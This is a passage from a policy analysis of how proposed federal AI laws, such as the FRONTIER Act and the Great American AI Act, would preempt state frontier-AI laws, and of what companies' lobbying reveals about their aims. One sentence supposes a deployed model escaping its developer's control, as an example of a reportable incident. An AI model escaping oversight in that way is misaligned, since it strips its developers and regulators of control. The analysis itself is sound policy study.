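The drafts range from Anthropic's first outline, which doesn't mention state law, to the House discussion draft of June 2026, which would have suspended every state law aimed at how developers build AI models. Most of the others would override state rules on a few subjects. The effect of several drafts on state law depends on a word or phrase, such as "new" or "more protective", that a court would have to interpret.

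### What the companies and think tanks want

Anthropic's July 2025 outline has no preemption clause, so a federal law based on it would override a state law only if a court found that the two conflicted. Few stricter state laws would conflict with it. For example, a developer could publish the framework that the outline requires and also have it audited to comply with a state law.

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that Congress should leave state law alone unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should override state law only in functions Congress has expressly chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Under its proposal, people could still sue under state law, and complying with the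 federal rules would not give a developer immunity or a presumption that it had done nothing wrong.

The condition is strict but hard to apply, because the "strongest measures" might be only the framework's firm recommendations or might also include the optional power to block a model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, falls short on either reading because it doesn't protect employees who report problems, which the framework firmly recommends. But Congress would judge whether its own law was strong enough, so the condition is advice to legislators that a court could not enforce. The rules on interpretation are more useful, since Congress could copy them into a statute. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would itself override some state laws.

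OpenAI has been less specific about its aims. In 2025 it asked for relief from state rules for companies that made certain federal or European commitments. In its 2026 blueprint, it proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress adopts the states' common rules, without settling whether a state could later adopt stricter ones. If Congress copied Illinois's yearly audit requirement, Illinois would lose little, but a state that wanted two audits a year might not be able to require them.

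Andreessen Horowitz proposes that Congress regulate how companies develop models and that states punish harmful uses. This would probably preempt SB 53, because that law regulates developers. The main disclosure left would then be the firm's proposed label of basic facts, which includes nothing about severe risks.

Dean Ball's draft statute would pause new state obligations for three years in four areas, including disclosure, the most relevant one here. The states would then regain their authority, but the draft's federal disclosure duties have no end date and would remain in force as a minimum.

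### The June draft and "specifically regulating"

The Great American AI Act, the U.S. House discussion draft, would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The words "continue in effect" mean that the ban would have applied to existing laws. It would have exempted generally applicable laws, state common-law remedies, and rules that apply when a company deploys a model or afterwards.

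The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the state laws the sponsors expected the draft to displace. Federal duties would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could have enforced those duties. The draft would also have displaced at least part of two other California laws without creating a binding federal equivalent. AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and voluntary standards would have replaced part of that law.

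Trahan's office objected to AB 2013 because it applies to start-ups as well as frontier laboratories. That is a reason to exempt start-ups, but the draft would have exempted every developer. The disclosures the draft would have required were mostly about catastrophic risk and would not have replaced the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires.

The office also called shared enforcement "cooperative federalism" and compared it with the Clean Air Act. The comparison is a little awkward, because the Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution than the federal government does.

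Lawyers disagreed about how far the ban went. Bullock, the LawAI researcher, says no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no firm precedent. He expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that California could not ban the sale of certain meat, because the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses and federal law barred the state from giving such orders. A state rule about selling chatbots could fail in the same way if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

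On that reading, he thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. These include a Texas statute that forbids developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's rewritten AI law, and some California privacy regulations on automated decisions. He was unsure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to save, but agreed that the distinction becomes less clear once a law requires changes to training or testing.

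The exemption for activities after deployment might have preserved parts of the frontier laws. For example, if a model already on sale escapes its developer's control, a state rule requiring a report of the escape applies to an event after deployment. Trahan's office evidently expected federal law to override the three statutes anyway. DLA Piper wrote more cautiously that the draft "could" preempt them, while the Washington Examiner suggested that the Illinois law would survive.

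The ban would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit requirements would have expired at the same time. Without renewal, developers would again have been subject to the state laws of 2026, and any new ones the states could pass quickly.

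### What counts as a "new" obligation?

The FRONTIER Act, which reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how they manage it, and reports of safety incidents.

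Its savings clause leaves four kinds of state law in force:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for people and companies that deploy or use AI, as long as the rules put no obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release;
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The June draft expressly protected common-law remedies, but the July bill does not mention them. An ordinary negligence suit would probably survive as general law. A developer might still argue that a verdict against it for failing to hire an outside auditor had in effect created a new obligation.

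Whether SB 53 survives depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean later than the Act, in which case the three state laws stand. It could mean additional to the federal duties, so that a state could repeat the Act's requirements but not exceed them. Or it could mean any obligation that comes from a state rather than the Act, in which case all three laws lose their main duties.

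A developer could reasonably argue that the ban applies to state laws already on the books, and a state attorney general could reasonably argue that it doesn't. The word "enforce" suggests that it does, but the sponsors dropped the June draft's words "continue in effect" and added "new", which suggests the opposite. In the July summary, Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that the clause "is aimed at" closely related state statutes and named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. This is good evidence that the sponsors wanted the ban to cover those laws, but judges who keep to the words of a statute might give a sponsor's summary little weight.

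The meaning of "new" determines whether some developers must be audited. Suppose a frontier developer had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $900 million on AI over the past three years. Illinois would require a yearly audit from 2028 because the company's revenue is over $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the company's AI spending is under $1 billion. If "new" refers to time, the company must hire an auditor. If it means additional to the federal duties, the Illinois audit is an extra obligation, and no government could require the company to have one.

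Section 9 also protects developers that the federal duties don't cover, because it applies to any organization that builds, trains or owns an AI model. Dogwood, the hypothetical laboratory that spent $4.5 billion in three years but earned only $40 million, would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and states could not impose one.

Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the limits on state law have no such delay. If SB 53 were preempted immediately, a developer could spend that year with no legal duty to publish or follow a framework.

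Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that courts might apply the clause to laws on AI risks to patients and consumers. The definition of incident reporting supports this worry because it includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and only some of the examples that follow concern catastrophes. If a state required developers of diagnostic software to report any error that injured a patient, a developer could argue that the rule falls within the definition, even though "frontier AI" appears in the section's heading.

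Section 9 might not preempt the strictest kind of state law. A statute that prohibited the release of any model able to give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would argue that it still conflicted with the Act, because Congress wanted verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. They could cite *Geier*, the car-safety case in which the Supreme Court found preemption beyond the statute's express preemption clause. They might win, but until a court decided, states that could no longer pass transparency laws would have some reason to try prohibitions, which developers would like much less.

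Utah's HB 286 is a useful test because the clause would bar some of its requirements but could leave another in force. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the bill's author, plans to bring it back in the coming session. If Utah passed it after the Act took effect, its requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents would be new on any reading, and section 9 would bar them. Broadband Breakfast calls these subjects the core of the bill. The bill also requires a child protection plan from large developers whose chatbots minors could foreseeably use, and that requirement could stand under the clause on minors.

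The bill would also let whistleblowers sue. That right would probably survive, because section 9 covers disclosure "by a developer" and an employee who goes to the authorities is not the developer. SB 53's protection for employees who report a danger would probably survive for the same reason, which matters because the July bill has no such protection.

### What counts as "more protective"?

Trahan's revision of 19 November would turn section 9 into a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast, more protective state laws would survive, though she had published only a summary of the revision by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say it would preempt only less stringent state laws. The two descriptions differ on state laws that are exactly as strict as the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches the July bill's, so it is unclear whether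 it would survive.

Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which law is more protective, a question Broadband Breakfast raised in its preview of a December debate on preemption. California's normal 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, but its ban on misleading statements is broader, because it covers more than what a developer writes in a transparency report. A court that compared the laws provision by provision would preempt California's deadline but not its ban, while a court that compared them as wholes would preempt both or neither.

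It can be hard to tell whether even a single state provision is stricter than the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents in which someone was hurt. Its deadline would be shorter than the federal one, but its rule would cover fewer incidents. Anthropic's suggestion that ambiguity should favour the states would settle such a case, but neither published description of the revision mentions a rule like that.

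### The effects on five state laws

The table applies each text to four existing laws and to a hypothetical stricter one. The hypothetical law would require large frontier developers to publish a risk report every month, undergo an audit twice a year and report every incident within 24 hours. For the floor version, the table assumes that Trahan keeps the three subjects in the July bill. The table leaves out OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz because their aims are too general to apply law by law.

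| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois audit duty | AB 2013 | Imaginary new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Stands unless a court finds a conflict | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Stands, unless Congress passes a strong enough law and chooses to occupy disclosure and reporting | Same | Stands, unless Congress passes a strong enough law and chooses to occupy outside evaluation | Stands | Barred only in the functions Congress has occupied |
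| Ball's draft statute | Disclosure duties probably pause for three years | Same | Unclear; audits are not one of the four areas | Unclear; depends on whether "disclosure" includes training data | Risk reports barred for three years; audits unclear |
| Great American AI Act | Gives way for three years, except perhaps duties that arise after deployment | Same | Gives way for three years | Gives way for three years | Barred for three years, with the same possible exception |
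| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties probably give way, depending on "new"; employee protections probably stand | Main duties probably give way, depending on "new" | Probably gives way, depending on "new" | Stands, because it does not concern catastrophic risk | Barred, with no expiry date |
| Trahan's floor version | Stricter provisions stand; the 15-day deadline probably gives way | Stands where stricter; unclear where equal | Stands for developers that the federal audit leaves out; otherwise unclear | Stands | Stands if a court finds it more protective |

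### The case for one national rule

The White House's March 2026 framework justifies preempting state laws by calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training affects what is sold to people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. The framework would still let states enforce general laws protecting children and consumers, control where companies build AI infrastructure, and regulate their own use of AI, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

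Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that America should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

The interstate argument is a good reason for Congress to act, but it supports a federal minimum that states may exceed as well as a limit that they may not. It is also stronger against some state laws than others. People in Ohio might lose a useful product if California banned a model, but they can read a developer's test results if California requires their publication. Fiefia accepts part of the argument. He told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is close to the one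 in section 9, although his own bill would regulate frontier models because Congress has not.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, is more concerned with conflicting duties. At the same panel, which Keith covered, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He also expected states to define AI products differently. He argued that small businesses would suffer most and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. He said he wanted a consistent standard that companies could follow in all fifty states, not preemption "for its own sake."

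Schruers's example is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve it, because section 9 leaves laws protecting minors to the states. The duties in the frontier laws seldom conflict in this way. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in New York and Illinois, as well as California's ordinary 15-day deadline. It may have to fill in three forms, though all three states accept some federal reports in place of their own. These laws mostly do not apply to small businesses. AB 2013 does, but the July bill would leave it in force.

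In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure is based on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, not an independent estimate.

Those assumptions have to be large. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax per dollar of economic output, so $561 billion in extra revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, all of it because states had stopped regulating AI. State laws could conceivably slow adoption that much if they made hospitals, banks and employers afraid to use AI. But the estimate covers state AI laws in general, while section 9 would displace only duties on catastrophic risk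 for a handful of developers. A bank considering a chatbot is unlikely to care whether the developer reports incidents to a state or to the federal government, so very little of the $600 billion counts in favour of the FRONTIER Act.

### The case for state authority

Opponents of preemption cite Congress's record. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, argued in a statement quoted by Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. That has held for frontier models so far, since three states passed laws on them between September 2025 and July 2026 and Congress passed none. MeriTalk reported a statement from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, that she would applaud any serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but would not accept tying the states' hands.

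Fiefia objected to a three-year ban, the term in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose limits would last until Congress repealed them.

Supporters of a national rule can reply that a federal agency can also move quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could tighten them without waiting for Congress. But the Under Secretary could not create a new kind of duty. If monthly risk reports proved necessary, for instance, Congress would probably have to require them, since the states could not.

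Fiefia also made the familiar argument that states are "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can test rules before Congress adopts them. The three frontier laws are very similar, but their few differences have been useful. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, Illinois added a yearly audit, and the July bill has both. A federal ceiling passed in October 2025, when only California had acted, would have prevented those states from making these changes.

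Supporters of preemption reply that one state's experiment affects other states too. If a state required a harmful test, developers would probably run it on the model they sell everywhere. A disclosure rule can also do harm, for example by making developers publish details that help an attacker. Opponents of preemption rarely address this, although existing laws reduce the danger from disclosure by allowing redactions.

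Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules. He told the panel that a strong enough federal law could serve as the common standard. That might satisfy companies if states saw little reason to add requirements, though states would still be free to do so. Broadband Breakfast asked whether a federal floor would leave the industry with the patchwork of rules it already has. It might for incident reports, because developers would have to report to the Commerce Department and to any state with stricter rules.

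### Bullock's verdict on the June draft

Bullock supports much stronger federal regulation, but he opposed the June draft because he thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good overall. He still called its safety provisions the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

He credits the framework with powers that no state can match. SB 53 lets a developer comply by publishing a document that covers every required subject but says very little. He cites xAI's framework as an example, calling it cursory and general. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these documents and write detailed rules for auditors. He admits that the department might do this badly, particularly since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been sceptical about AI safety. But he thinks it would be worth having the legal powers in place before a crisis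 made officials want to use them.

He weighs this against the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. He regards the existing state laws as a foundation, and expects that as AI becomes more dangerous, legislatures will pass measures that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. The draft would have blocked those measures. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, the draft might have left the country indefinitely with a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later.

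He would have accepted a narrower exchange, in which Congress replaced only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thought most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it. He also criticized opponents who rejected the draft outright, arguing that without a statute the executive branch would keep improvising, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic's model in June.

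The sponsors partly met his objection in July. Section 9 is close to the exchange he described, and it leaves AB 2013 and most child safety laws alone. But he worried more about future state laws, and the July bill is worse on that point in one respect. The June draft would have returned the states' authority after three years, while section 9 would keep states from strengthening rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for as long as the Act remained in force.

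## Is displacing state law the aim?

A federal transparency law could displace SB 53 and the other state laws even if its drafters didn't intend it to. One company might ask Congress for a single rule because it sells the same model in fifty states. Another might want to get rid of the state laws and offer a mild federal rule in exchange. Both could send Congress the same text, so the best evidence of purpose is how each company behaved when states tried to legislate.

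The companies have taken different positions on state AI laws. In 2025, Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz backed banning these laws without imposing any federal duties. Anthropic opposed the ban and has since supported several state laws. OpenAI wanted relief from state rules in 2025, but in 2026 it endorsed the strictest state law on frontier models. Google's public record on state bills is too thin to judge.

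### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of conduct would suggest that an organization mainly wants to remove state laws:

- it asks Congress to override them without putting federal duties in their place;
- it fights state bills that require roughly what it would accept from Congress;
- it rejects a federal floor;
- it spends money against the politicians who write state laws.

Opposition to a state bill reveals most about a company's motives when the bill copies a law the company already follows. If Utah enacted California's law word for word, a developer could repost its California framework and send the same incident reports to Utah. A company worried only about having to follow fifty different sets of rules should hardly mind, so strong opposition would suggest that a company dislikes the duties themselves.

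Accepting a federal floor, which states could exceed, would be strong evidence that a company's aim is not to displace state law, because the company would give up the chance to override stricter laws. Rejecting a floor is much weaker evidence that displacement is the aim, because a company that sincerely wants uniform rules also has reason to fear that states will keep adding to the federal minimum.

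Lobbying through trade groups makes companies' aims harder to trace. CCIA's members include Google and Meta, but readers can't tell from its testimony which members asked for it. A company can benefit from a group's lobbying while staying silent or even praising the bill.

### The moratorium and SB 53

While Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium in 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called it a "top priority" for big technology companies like Meta and venture capital firms like Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's and Google's positions on the moratorium itself are unclear, though both had asked the White House that March for federal action to displace state rules on frontier models.

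Support for the moratorium is good evidence that a company cared more about removing state laws than about what replaced them. The evidence is weaker for frontier AI laws, because no state had enacted one yet. Bloomberg Government listed deepfakes, artists' rights and algorithmic discrimination among the subjects of existing state laws. A company like Meta, with consumer products in every state, may have been thinking mostly of those laws.

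Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it, while still saying it would prefer federal rules. Amodei had been less sure about the vetoed SB 1047. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt*, that the precise tests in that bill would have been too rigid, and that SB 53 could go even further. In December, Anthropic asked Congress for a federal law "enshrining these practices", meaning the main duties that SB 53 had just made compulsory.

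OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 the same day by calling for "clear, nationwide rules, not a patchwork", as NBC News reported in *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*. A month earlier, he had asked Newsom to let developers meet state requirements through federal or European commitments. Two trade groups, CTA and Chamber of Progress, were lobbying against the bill, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. No patchwork of frontier laws existed then, although the groups could reasonably have feared that SB 53 would start one.

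Some of the companies had become friendlier to SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, notes that Meta called the bill a "positive step" and that OpenAI was "really pleased" with its provision on federal incident-reporting rules. OpenAI's praise is consistent with wanting a single rule. Meta's remark is harder to interpret, because a company gives up little by praising a bill that is about to become law.

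### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required audits. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that requirement disappeared after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Governor Hochul also persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and lower the penalties. These changes weakened the law and brought it closer to California's, so a company could have welcomed them for either reason. OpenAI said afterwards it had worked with New York's lawmakers on the law.

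In Illinois, the companies' purposes are easier to distinguish because they backed competing bills. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills in other states, told Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement.

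Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and incident reports. The latter bill would also have made developers liable if their models seriously harmed children.

SB 3444 offered developers a similar bargain without preemption, giving them protection from heavier burdens in exchange for a light duty. OpenAI was willing to take that bargain from a single state, which suggests that it cared about how strict the rules were as well as how many there were.

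OpenAI then changed course. By the time the Illinois House passed SB 315, the law with yearly outside audits, both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling the law "one of the strongest" of its kind. It is hard to see why OpenAI would support an audit duty that neither California nor New York had if it still mainly wanted to keep state rules weak. OpenAI might also have endorsed SB 315 to influence the federal law it expected to follow. Its spokesperson had told Munis in April that the company hoped state laws would "inform a national framework". In September, OpenAI also endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in California.

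NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315. NetChoice (2026) testified that the audit requirement was impossible to comply with because frontier safety audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. TechNet objected in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as Capitol Wolf reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Later amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include.

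NetChoice's complaint about the shortage of auditors has some merit, since Fathom's interviews with assessors found a similar gap. But the complaint would apply equally to a federal audit requirement, so it is an objection to requiring audits rather than to requirements that differ from state to state. Google, Meta and xAI did not immediately reply to reporters' questions about the bill, so their positions remain unclear.

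### What happened to Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, comes close to copying California's SB 53. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Fiefia removed a mandatory third-party audit and a plan for safety protocol standards before the first hearing. The main difference from SB 53 was the child protection plan.

Andrew Wood of TechNet and May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute spoke against the bill at the hearing on 27 January 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list no AI developer among the speakers on either side. Anthropic did not testify, although the bill resembled its own July 2025 proposal. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

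Wood said the bill went "well beyond" the California and New York laws and mixed child safety with technical rules for frontier models. It did cover more subjects. He also complained of faster timelines, but the bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents was the same as California's and much longer than New York's 72 hours. He may have had other deadlines in mind. TechNet could have asked Fiefia to drop the child protection plan and supported the rest, but Cabrera doesn't report that it did.

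On 5 February, the full House "circled" the bill, which put it on hold without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) attributes the motion to the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, and says that the White House had sent its memo days earlier. But the memo is dated 12 February, a week after the hold listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the state senate, but the bill tracker of Better Utah, an advocacy group, shows that it never left the House, which sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March.

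So the memo can't have caused the hold, though earlier White House pressure may have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence long and includes no reasons.

The memo probably kept the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for the bill, told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Some of the opposition came from within Utah. Daniel McCay, the state senator whom Fiefia later beat in a primary, told Riccardi (*Trump wants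 to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026) that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

The administration also pressed legislators elsewhere. Riccardi says AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri stalled because the administration opposed them. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump in March to protest the pressure.

TechNet, which openly opposed HB 286, is the only industry group with a documented part in the Utah case. Neither Axios nor Riccardi names a developer or investor that asked the White House to intervene. Model Republic blames David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser and himself a technology investor, but his conduct as an official isn't evidence of what any company wanted. A company could have lobbied in private, which committee minutes would not record.

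The involvement of the bill's supporters is better documented. Encode AI, an advocacy group, gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 shortly before he introduced the bill and later paid for polling and mass text messages. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* presents this as liberal interference in a conservative state, but it does show that organized outside groups worked on both sides.

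### Where the money went

Two political networks together spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic. After the elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million and Public First's at more than $63 million.

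Anthropic's gifts went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a first donation of $20 million and said the policies it hoped to advance included "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither donation could be used to influence an election. The gifts can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that pays for its policy work with Anthropic's money has more of its other money left for campaigns. Even so, Anthropic was paying for opposition to preemption without stronger safeguards, which would make little sense if it aimed to remove state laws while accepting little federal regulation in return.

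On the other side, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), a newsletter article based on reporting by the Intercept and NOTUS. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. He backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected to the group's campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Brockman's money can't be counted as OpenAI's, but he is the company's president and was funding opposition to a state legislator while OpenAI said it supported state laws.

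*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives much higher totals of $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, mostly to Republicans. Those sums seem to cover their political giving in general, so they are poor evidence about state AI laws.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, which he lost in June. By then the group supported the final RAISE Act. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, cited that support in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) as proof that the group wasn't against state laws. CNBC explains that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the act.

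Vlasto's defence is only partly convincing. The group could accept a state law that matched California's, which is consistent with wanting uniform rules. But after the dispute over the law was settled, it spent millions opposing Bores, who had wanted a stricter one. Its purpose was most likely to discourage other legislators from seeking stricter laws. Bores said the industry wanted to make an example of him.

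The group's other spending is less informative. Many of the candidates it supported had safe seats and little record on AI, and it spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Meta and Google are not among the named donors to either network, but both could spend through their own committees or trade groups. Federal lobbying filings don't help much, because a company has to list the issues and bills it lobbied on but not which side it took.

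### How well the two explanations fit

The innocent explanation, that companies want one rule instead of many, is strongest for state AI laws as a whole because there are so many of them. A company that wants one rule also has a reason to hurry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". A company could therefore ask for preemption before agreeing on the federal duties and still sincerely want both.

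This explanation is weaker for frontier AI laws. Crowell & Moring thinks California, New York and Illinois have already "effectively created a national compliance standard". If so, a single federal rule would save very little for companies with billions in revenue.

The suspicious explanation is that the industry can't stop states from legislating, so it offers Congress a weak rule in return for ending the states' strong ones. Andreessen Horowitz's plan, which would replace state rules on development with a label of basic facts, comes close to this. Developers would benefit even if Congress never acted, as long as calls for a national law persuaded states to wait. NOTUS's reporters, quoted by HR NEWS, considered "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking enforcement of state AI laws.

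The table sets out the evidence and marks where it is missing.

| | Asked for preemption without binding federal duties | Conduct on state bills | Would accept a federal floor | Political money | Closer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No; opposed the moratorium | Backed SB 53, SB 3261 and SB 315; opposed SB 3444. Gap: SB 813, AB 1405 | Gap; its draft bill would override some state laws | $40 million to Public First Action, not for elections | Innocent |
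| OpenAI | Yes, in March 2025; not in 2026. Gap: moratorium | Sought a way around SB 53's duties; backed SB 3444, then SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Gap | Its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Gap: the company itself | Suspicious in 2025, more innocent since mid-2026 |
| Meta | Yes; backed the moratorium | Praised SB 53 around the time it became law. Gap: the other bills | Gap | Gap | Suspicious, on one main piece of evidence |
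| Google | Asked for federal law to replace state frontier rules, with no duties specified. Gap: moratorium | Gap | Gap | Gap | Cannot be judged |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes; backed the moratorium | Gap on the bills discussed here | No; wants states kept out of model development | Its founders are major donors to Leading the Future | Suspicious |
| Trade groups | CCIA and TechNet sought national rules but specified few or no duties | Chamber of Progress and CTA opposed SB 53; NetChoice, CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress criticized or opposed SB 315; TechNet opposed HB 286 | Gap; CCIA wants the same rules in every state | Gap | Suspicious on frontier bills |

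Anthropic wants to displace some state law, and its draft bill would do so. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural with a comprehensive federal approach. But Anthropic has consistently asked for strong federal duties first, and in the meantime it has supported state laws that impose burdens on it. Sacks's charge that the company wants rules only large companies can afford is a separate issue, which these tests don't settle.

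Andreessen Horowitz is fairly open about wanting to displace state law, since its roadmap assigns the regulation of model development to Congress. The firm may sincerely believe that state rules would hurt start-ups, but that is a poor reason to override the state frontier laws, which mostly exempt start-ups.

OpenAI is the hardest to classify. Its letter to Newsom and its support for SB 3444 fit the suspicious explanation, while its endorsement of SB 315 and its call for mandatory federal rules fit the innocent one. The newer positions deserve more weight because they include duties that OpenAI had earlier tried to avoid. They would be more convincing if the company also publicly accepted Trahan's floor, which would let Illinois keep its audit and other states require more.

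## Would a duty to disclose be enough?

California's first eleven months under SB 53 suggest that a duty to disclose is useful but not enough. The law makes developers' written promises binding and lets outsiders check them. But it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which the company regards as its most serious incident of this kind. California appears to have relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI over the attack.

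SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the work of Newsom's expert group. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the problem behind it. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is supposed to help in three ways:

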